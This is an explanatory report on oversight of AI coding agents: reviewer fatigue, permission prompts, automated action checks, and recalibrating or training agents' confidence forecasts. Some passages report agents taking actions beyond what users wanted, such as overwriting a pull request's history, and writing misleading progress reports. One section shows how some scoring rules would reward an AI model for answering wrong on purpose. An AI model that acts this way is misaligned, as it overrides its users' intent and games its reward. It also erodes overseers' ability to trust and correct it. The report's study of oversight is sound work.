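This is only an illustration, because the catch rates come from prompts that take seconds to answer, while the review in the running example takes half an hour. A ten-second prompt costs about 0.006 units. If a bad command costs 10 units, then even at a catch rate of 5% the prompt is worth showing for any command with less than about a 98.9% chance of being safe.

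The formula also treats d as fixed, although each review may lower it for the next. Suppose that one more review lowers the catch rate by half a percentage point in each of the next 20 reviews, and that 30% of the runs in those reviews have failed. The expected extra loss is

20 × 0.005 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.3 units

The review therefore costs 1.3 units instead of 1. With a catch rate of about 80%, this lowers the threshold from 0.875 to about 0.84, so the Open Library patch, forecast at 85%, would no longer go to a reviewer. The hidden cost is the same whether or not a review finds a fault, but a needless review has no benefit to offset it. These figures are invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much each review of an agent's finished work weakens the next.

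### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Neither figure shows how carefully they review, because most commands are probably safe and people may reject a sound plan when they simply prefer another approach. Anthropic also reports, more worryingly, that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and that almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Nearly all of those users have a rule broad enough to let almost any command through.

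Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most said they still checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A tool that stops asking after 50 approvals may therefore be responding only to its user's fatigue.

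Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that experienced Claude Code users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. In its data, newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

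That is plausible, but the data don't show whether users interrupt in time to prevent damage. Users who approve every action can reject a bad one at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

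### Habituation or earned trust?

Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth to the last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

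A general increase in leniency doesn't explain this, because approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. But the agents were updated during 2025, and if their code improved, the rise in approval would reflect justified trust rather than habituation.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more lenient also commented less. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would still inspect the code as deeply. This is weak evidence, since comments often point out problems, and better code would attract fewer of them from an equally careful reader. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues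 acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and without one the data fit both habituation and justified trust.

A team could separate the two by planting known faults, a remedy proposed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). If reviewers approve more work but still catch the same share of planted faults, their trust is probably earned. The test also gives a direct but rough estimate of d. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted faults, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 64%, and the test has used 50 reviews.

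### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when each escalation tires the reviewer. A program called a guard scores each action for risk, allows those below a cut-off and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions labelled by hand, 83 of which needed approval or blocking.

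| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A middle rate of escalation works best. A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through itself, while one that escalates everything tires the reviewer before many of the dangerous actions arrive. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, and Turan says it follows from the assumed fatigue. The set of actions is also unusual, since two thirds of them are dangerous.

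The result also depends on the guard's ability to rank actions. If the guard chose which actions to escalate at random, each extra review would have at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, so escalating everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. Escalating less is safer only when the guard can leave out actions that are less likely to be dangerous. Coding agents' forecasts of their own success rank runs with close to chance accuracy, so using them to reduce a reviewer's workload would bring little of this benefit.

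### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Prompting people less often may not improve their decisions straight away. Yan compared approval of every action with two arrangements that required approval less often. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
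| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model asked about all 7 unrequested actions, so 70% of its prompts should have been refused, compared with 39% when every action needed the user's approval. People still blocked no more of these actions. Participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The exercise involved only about two minutes of decision time, so it can't show whether fewer prompts would keep people alert over a working day.

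Another approach replaces many small approvals with one review at the end. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer user interactions. The paper also analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. A final review can show the actual changes, but it can't undo a password leak, and the 112-task test didn't measure whether people catch more faults this way.

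Reviewing a plan before the work starts also lets the reviewer see each action in the context of the other steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Deleting a folder, for example, can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether an earlier step copied its contents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review alongside warnings about irreversible actions. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan, so the finished work still needs a check.

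Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking work approved during a long run of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotation and adds that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work. Neither paper tests these measures. Rotation could lower the catch rate if it replaces a tired reviewer who knows the code with a fresh one who doesn't.

### Automated first checks

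An automated check doesn't get tired, but it makes both kinds of error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check, with a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful and a slower stage that reconsiders those blocks. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but misses rose to 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

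The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so a misleading progress report can't influence it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a check with these error rates would stop about 8 of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. A person who had to review every block might soon stop paying attention. In auto mode, however, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms use computing time rather than human attention.

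Early results from real use are encouraging for auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

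A check for dangerous actions also doesn't test whether the finished work is correct. The failed Open Library patch added one harmless-looking line, so there was no reason for a permission check to block it. Having another model judge the patch would not easily replace human review, because the models that Cuadron and Gupta tested on such judgements did little better than guessing. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

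## Correcting confidence without retraining the agent

An operator can correct an agent's forecasts before comparing them with the threshold. This correction, called recalibration, applies a function fitted to past forecasts and outcomes and leaves the agent unchanged.

### Three ways to fit a correction

Platt scaling works on log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the same form that Shaikh used to add up evidence during a run. It multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by one number, adds another, and turns the result back into a probability:

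corrected p = σ(a · log-odds(p) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A logistic regression on past runs finds the a and b that make the observed outcomes most likely. Suppose an operator knows the outcomes of 200 runs. The agent rated 100 of them at 0.95, and 70 succeeded. It rated the other 100 at 0.60, and 28 succeeded. The log-odds of the two forecasts are 2.944 and 0.405, and those of the two success rates are 0.847 and −0.944. With only two groups, the fitted line passes through both points:

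a = (0.847 + 0.944) / (2.944 − 0.405) ≈ 0.705

b = 0.847 − 0.705 × 2.944 ≈ −1.229

A new forecast of 0.85, like the one for the Open Library patch, has log-odds of 1.735. The correction gives 0.705 × 1.735 − 1.229 ≈ −0.006, or a probability of 0.50. For a corrected forecast of 0.9, the agent would have to state 0.992.

The correction changes the decision for the runs rated at 0.95. A user who trusted that figure would accept all 100 runs, and the 30 failures would cost 300 units. After correction to 0.70, the user would send all 100 to a reviewer, which would cost 100 units.

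Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds of each forecast by a number T, chosen to give the best logarithmic score on past runs. For these 200 runs the best T is about 4.3, which turns 0.95 into 0.67 and 0.60 into 0.52. The 0.52 is still far from the true 28%, because dividing log-odds can't move a forecast from above one half to below it. This makes the method a poor choice for an agent that expects to succeed on most runs but fails on most of them.

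Isotonic regression assumes only that success rates never fall as forecasts rise. It sorts past runs by forecast, replaces each forecast with the success rate of its group, and merges neighbouring groups when the one with the higher forecast succeeded less often. If runs rated 0.70 succeeded 45% of the time and an equal number rated 0.80 succeeded 35% of the time, both groups get 40%. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes that this flexibility increases variance, and *NEXUS* (2026), a safety monitor for agents that use tools, uses Platt scaling by default because isotonic regression can overfit a small data set.

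All three methods need finished runs with known outcomes. Even a hundred runs give only a rough estimate. If 70 succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. The outcomes also have to cover the whole range of forecasts. An operator who learns only the results of reviewed runs has no data on the high forecasts, which matter most for a threshold of 0.9. Reviewing a random sample of accepted work would provide that data.

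In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102 without materially changing how well they ranked cases. Fitting the correction required known outcomes from the same domain, so the paper treats the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve, not as a method ready for use.

### What recalibration cannot change

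Platt scaling (when a is positive) and temperature scaling both keep the forecasts in the same order, so neither changes AUROC. Isotonic regression can turn different forecasts into ties, but it never reverses their order.

If an agent succeeds on 35% of its runs and has an AUROC near 0.55, much like GPT-5.2-Codex when it judged finished patches, the simplest way to calibrate it is to forecast 35% every time. A better correction would keep the agent's slight ability to rank successful runs above failed ones, but this barely helps. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow two bell curves of equal width, 95% of the calibrated forecasts will lie between about 27% and 43%. A rule that sends runs with forecasts below 90% to a reviewer would therefore still send every run.

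The same bell-curve model shows how good the ranking would have to be before an agent with a 35% success rate could save many reviews.

| AUROC | Share of runs with a calibrated forecast of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | practically none |
| 0.80 | 1.4% |
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

A score can therefore have a very low calibration error without being informative. *Knowing the Store* (2026) recalibrated a score for whether an agent's memory covered a question. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error from 0.174 to 0.015, and a logistic correction reduced it to 0.003. But the memory covered only 35 of the 588 questions, so a constant forecast of 6% would also have been almost perfectly calibrated. The score did carry some information, since the memory covered 18% of the questions the score flagged, compared with 6% overall, but the calibration error doesn't show this.

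### Looking for bugs before giving an estimate

A different prompt can change the ranking of forecasts as well as their level. Kaddour and colleagues told some of their assessors to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance that a finished patch was correct. For the Open Library patch, an assessor with this prompt found that the function that builds the response would still leave out the new field, even if the search returned it. It estimated a 25% chance of success, compared with the ordinary assessor's 85%.

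Across all the patches, the prompt reduced every model's calibration error, but the forecasts remained too high. The researchers also tried combining the forecast made before the run with the ordinary one made after it.

| Forecast used | ECE: GPT-5.2-Codex | ECE: Gemini 3 Pro | ECE: Claude Opus 4.5 | AUROC: GPT | AUROC: Gemini | AUROC: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the run, ordinary prompt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
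| After the run, bug-finding prompt | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Lower of before and after | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Average of before and after | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Higher of before and after | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered forecasts by almost the same amount on sound patches (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). A uniform shift adds no information, and Platt scaling of the ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01. That low ECE is less useful than it looks, because a constant forecast of 35% would have an ECE of zero on the same runs.

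The other two models showed signs of getting better at telling failed patches from sound ones. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on sound ones, Claude's fell by 16 and 8, and AUROC rose for both. The difference between the two drops is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so a larger test could still show that the prompt mostly shifts forecasts downwards for these models too.

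Taking the lower of two estimates also improved calibration, but any rule that lowers forecasts will do that when the forecaster is overconfident. For GPT and Claude, the higher estimate ranked runs best, despite having the worst calibration. With only 100 tasks, this could easily be chance, but if it held up in a larger sample, it would be better to take the higher estimate and then correct it with Platt scaling.

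The bug-finding assessor took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per run, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary one. The extra 29 cents is trivial compared with half an hour of an engineer's time, so the prompt would pay for itself if it safely saved even a few reviews in a hundred. For GPT, the prompt offers no such saving, because it doesn't improve the ranking, and a correction that costs almost nothing to run gives better calibration.

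### Combining the confidence of many steps

An agent can also state its confidence at every step of a run. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three ways of reducing the resulting series to one figure. For a run with step confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, the last value is 0.95, the mean is 0.85 and the minimum is 0.60. Using the minimum assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step. As a run gets longer, the minimum can fall but never rise, even if nothing has gone wrong.

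The table shows the results for a standard agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Step confidences combined by | ALFWorld: ECE | ALFWorld: AUROC | WebShop: ECE | WebShop: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.342 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.329 | 0.608 |

The minimum had the lowest calibration error but by far the worst ranking. Since an operator can correct calibration afterwards but not ranking, the last value is the best starting point on these tasks. It may not be on others, because an agent in a household simulator can often see whether it has finished the chore, while a coding agent usually can't see the tests its patch must pass.

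On ALFWorld, keeping each stated confidence and the reason for it in the agent's working memory also cut the calibration error of the last stated confidence from 0.306 to 0.109 and raised AUROC to 0.963. A version that also made the agent reconsider when its confidence was low raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. However, reconsidering often increased the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so it can make an agent more confident in a bad plan.

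### Evidence from the whole run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, or HTC, uses much more of the run than a stated number. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start from the probabilities that the language model gave to the words it wrote at each step. They summarise these in 48 features of four kinds:

- 19 describe how confidence changes from step to step, including sudden drops.
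- 10 describe how much it varies within a step.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 5 describe the run's length and how its text is spread across steps.

A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. One version uses all 48, and a reduced version drops those that add little. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. They had at most 500 for each of eight benchmarks, and neural networks were less accurate and less stable with 100 to 400 runs from one benchmark. Because the regression weighs many features, it can change which runs rank as more likely to succeed, which Platt scaling can't do.

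| | SimpleQA (factual questions) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, confidence stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, last-step probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| ECE, reduced HTC | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, confidence stated by the agent | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, last-step probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
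| AUROC, reduced HTC | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

HTC's biggest lead in calibration was on Humanity's Last Exam, probably largely because the agent rarely succeeded there and temperature scaling can't bring a forecast below one half. Platt scaling can, but the comparison didn't include it. If the agent succeeded one time in ten, a constant forecast of 10% would also get HTC's Brier score of 0.090. The gains in AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features help.

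The method improved calibration for all six language models tested on SimpleQA and both agent frameworks tested on GPQA. When the researchers pooled seven benchmarks, AUROC rose to 0.843, but the five features for length and text reached 0.783 on their own. Some of this performance may come from identifying which benchmark a run belongs to, and therefore how hard it is, which wouldn't help an operator choose between two attempts at similar tasks.

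HTC needs the model's word probabilities, which not every provider makes available. The labels came from another language model, which agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.03 is smaller than the likely error in the labels. Most of the tasks were questions with short answers, and none involved changing a large code base.

### Moving to new tasks and new agents

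A correction fitted on one kind of task can fail on another even when it still ranks runs equally well. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained HTC on SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, where it worked slightly better than a version trained on HotpotQA. They also trained it on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. There it ranked runs as well as a directly trained version, with an AUROC of 0.645 for both, but its success estimates were far too high, and ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031.

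The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The general calibrator had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA (0.118 versus 0.142), but its Brier score and AUROC were worse. Its Brier score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting a 50% chance of success for every run.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) tested transfer to new agents instead of new tasks. It used the design from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which two classifiers estimate an agent's chances of success and failure during a run. Platt scaling on held-out runs calibrates both estimates, and the system stops a run when either one crosses a threshold. Cao set the threshold at 0.95 and used 4,989 runs by ten coding models on SWE-bench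 Verified, each time training the classifiers on nine models and testing them on the tenth.

The classifiers did well on average. Of the 2,465 runs they predicted would succeed, 132 (5.4%) failed. In the running example, accepting all of these runs would cost 1,320 units, just over half the cost of reviewing them.

For GPT-5-mini, the same policy would have lost money. The classifiers predicted success for 235 of its runs with an average confidence of about 97%, but only 78% succeeded. Accepting those runs would have cost about 510 units, compared with 235 for reviewing them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the classifiers erred in the other direction, and their failure predictions were about 11 points too confident. Both errors remained when Cao changed the training models, the tasks and the threshold, or adjusted the forecasts for each model's true success rate.

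Cao had also tested whether calibration errors differ widely between agents by scoring pairs of new agents with the same classifiers. The typical difference within a pair was 2 points for success predictions and 4 for failure predictions, too small to meet the criterion set in advance. The classifiers therefore worked on most of the new agents, but a few agents had serious errors that were not visible in the average. Cao recommends checking calibration on each new agent before relying on it.

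A second test, on command-line tasks from TerminalBench, was mostly inconclusive. The classifiers made no success predictions for GPT-5-mini and too few failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 to show whether the earlier error with that model recurred. The main test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the classifiers had learned from other models' attempts at the same 500 tasks, whereas a company's next task is usually new.

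### Choosing the threshold from observed costs

An operator with past outcomes can skip the correction and search directly for the threshold with the lowest total cost. Each candidate threshold costs 1 unit for every run below it and 10 for every failure above it. With the 200 runs from the Platt example, accepting everything costs 1,020 units, reviewing only the runs rated 0.60 costs 400, and reviewing everything costs 200, so the lowest-cost threshold is above 0.95. A threshold picked this way will have a somewhat lower cost on the runs used to choose it than on new ones, so the operator should measure its cost on a separate batch.

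Recalibration doesn't improve the best available threshold if it keeps the forecasts in the same order, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibration Is Not Control*. Any group of runs that a threshold on the corrected forecasts could select can also be selected with a threshold on the original ones. In their ALFWorld data, Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the loss from bad decisions did not change once they had chosen the thresholds again. Isotonic regression made decisions based on another score worse because it turned useful differences into ties.

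Calibrated forecasts are useful even when error costs vary, because teams can apply different thresholds to the same forecasts. A threshold tuned for one cost ratio doesn't help a team choose the threshold for another.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues also question whether the chance of failure is the right thing to predict. They replayed runs to the same point and compared continuing, handing over to a stronger agent, and quitting. Among runs with an estimated failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, because many of the tasks could no longer be completed. They then trained a controller on these results and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger agent. It handed over 35% of tasks instead of 48%, and 45% succeeded instead of 37%.

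The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer. When the researchers replaced this check with one that supplied the right answer, the reduction in average loss from bad decisions grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on the mathematics questions, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the factual ones. A weak helper may therefore have limited the gain in mathematics, while on the factual questions the estimated risk of failure seems to have been a better guide already. How much a human reviewer can fix also varies, so it is useful to record both whether the work had failed and whether the review fixed it.

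### Limiting the failure rate among accepted runs

The threshold with the lowest total error cost on past runs does not guarantee performance on future runs. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin to provide such a guarantee. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) describes a version for deciding whether to accept a run or review it. The operator chooses a maximum failure rate α among accepted runs, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding that rate, such as 5%.

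The procedure starts at the strictest threshold that at least 20 held-out runs pass. It calculates the failure rate among those n runs and adds a margin, which in the simplest version is

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

If the total is no more than α, the threshold passes and the procedure tries the next lower one. It stops at the first threshold that doesn't pass and keeps the lowest one that did. The failure rate among future accepted runs will then be at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

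This requires the held-out runs to be independent draws from the same population as future runs, but it doesn't require calibrated forecasts. The guarantee applies to accepted runs as a group, so some of them may have a much higher risk than 10%, and it would be better to review those.

An operator who fixes a single threshold in advance needs 29 accepted runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate among accepted runs is below 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing n accepted runs without a failure would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29. More serious failures call for a lower limit on the rate, which takes far more runs to establish.

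| Cost of an accepted failure, in reviews | Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 50 | 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 473 |

These are counts of accepted runs. If only one run in five is above the threshold, collecting 29 accepted runs takes about 145 finished runs. A good threshold can also fail the test by chance. If accepted runs fail 5% of the time, there is only a 23% chance that 29 in a row will all succeed. The margin in the formula above is stricter and would require 185 accepted runs without a failure, because it also has to work for losses that aren't just success or failure. Kotte tests tighter margins that need less data.

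No margin can make up for an agent that usually fails. Kotte shows that if a share μ of all runs fail, at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all runs must go to review to keep the failure rate among the rest at or below α. For an agent with a 35% success rate and a 10% target for α, that is 61% of runs, even if its confidence scores perfectly separate failures from successes. With an AUROC near 0.55, nearly all runs would need review.

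The weakest part of the method is its assumption that future runs will resemble past ones. Kotte tested the method on language models that extracted information, answered questions and classified text. Applying a threshold chosen on one data set to another on which the models failed more often than the target allowed still left the failure rate above the target in 14 of 16 cases. Replacing an agent's underlying model or moving the agent to another code base could cause a similar shift, so the operator would need to collect 29 new runs afterward.

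## Training agents to give calibrated forecasts

Recalibration does little for an agent whose forecasts barely distinguish correct patches from faulty ones. Training could help more because it can change how the agent judges its work as well as the forecast it reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reasoning models usually receive a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on its reward.

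### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtract the Brier penalty from the correctness score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. This is the reward that came from averaging the quiz over all thresholds, so both honesty and accuracy pay.

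Some proper scoring rules would reward deliberate wrong answers if they replaced the Brier term. With a logarithmic penalty, a right answer given with confidence c would score 1 + ln c, and a wrong one ln(1 − c). A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could instead score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Under this reward, answering wrong on purpose has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

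Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
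| The same, with a second model judging its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy, and its ranking of answers worsened less on unfamiliar questions than the second model's did. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The ECE of 0.03 makes the method look better than it is, though. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 that a constant forecast of 62% would have scored. Ranking answers by the average probability of their words, which requires no confidence training, worked slightly better than RLCR on HotpotQA (0.72) but worse on the other sets (0.60).

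### Agents that search

Xuan and colleagues, who found that search raised a small model's confidence in wrong answers, also trained search agents to state their confidence. They worried that RLCR gives a right answer and a wrong one the same reward, 0, when the stated confidence is 0. Their alternative keeps the two apart:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)

wrong answer: −β₂c²

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. With β₁ and β₂ both equal to 1, this is RLCR with a right answer worth 2 instead of 1. Unequal values can distort the forecast. If β₂ is nine times β₁, an agent with a 90% chance of success earns the highest average reward by reporting 0.5, the same distortion as multiplying the error on failed runs by nine.

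The agents ran on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and searched a local copy of Wikipedia. In the best cases, training with calibration rewards cut ECE by 68% and raised AUROC by 17% compared with the baselines, and accuracy stayed competitive with the separated reward. The improvement carried over to live web search, and the method also worked for mathematics with a code interpreter. However, one of the baselines was temperature scaling with T fixed at 1.5 instead of fitted to past results. The agents gave a single confidence in a short answer, which is closer to a quiz than to a long coding run.

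### Scoring each step against the final outcome

A supervisor who wants to stop a bad run early needs forecasts during the run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Ashutosh Hathidara trains an agent to state at every step the chance that the whole run will succeed. He doesn't ask whether the current step is correct, because many different actions can lead to success and only the outcome gives a clear label.

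The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes several attempts at each task and reinforces outputs that score above the group's average. Those attempts have to finish anyway, so their outcomes supply the labels at no extra cost. In one version of the live training, the reward for a step is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e is 1 if the agent states its confidence in the required format. The middle term keeps forecasts away from 0 and 1, but it also makes the rule improper. If the true chance of success is p, the best forecast to report is (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 0.79 when p is 0.9 and 0.86 when success is certain. A user who reviews runs with forecasts below 0.9 would have to convert these reports back into probabilities or review every run.

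Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld (a set of text-adventure games). This stage also rewarded the agent for reproducing the recorded action, so it never had to act on its own choices. The table gives the AUROC of several signals, measured step by step against the final outcome.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
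| Stated confidence, after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Entropy of the agent's words, before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with step number and length factored out | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The rise in AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 overstates what the agent learned. Before training, the agent often left out its confidence, and the analysis counted each missing forecast as 0.5. When it did give a forecast, AUROC was already 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. In both environments, step number and output length predicted success better than the trained forecasts did, without any information about what the agent thought. Step number is informative because a run that has reached its fortieth step has probably gone wrong. The last row shows that training added something beyond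 what step number and output length predict, most clearly in WebShop, although the WebShop data contained only about 20 successful steps.

In WebShop, agents trained with six different confidence rewards were about equally good at giving higher confidence to successes than to failures, with AUROC from 0.820 to 0.882 and overlapping intervals. Training without a confidence reward reached 0.559. One of the six rewards used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule. AUROC measures only ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of reward is unimportant for calibration.

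The live training used ALFWorld, with 120 rounds of six attempts at each of four tasks. Hathidara ran the training once with each of four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of that drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful ones, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. Always forecasting the true rate would have given about the same Brier score as the trained agents had, roughly 0.05. With the reward shown above, average confidence settled at 0.16, close to the 0.18 that the formula for the best report gives.

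### Difficulty, depth or foresight

An AUROC pooled across tasks reflects both how well the forecasts predict the outcome of a particular attempt and how well they separate easy tasks from hard ones. Here it also reflects depth, or how far into a run each step is, because the step number is related to how the run is going. Hathidara separates these three effects by changing which steps AUROC compares.

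| Steps compared | What can raise AUROC | Before live training | After live training |
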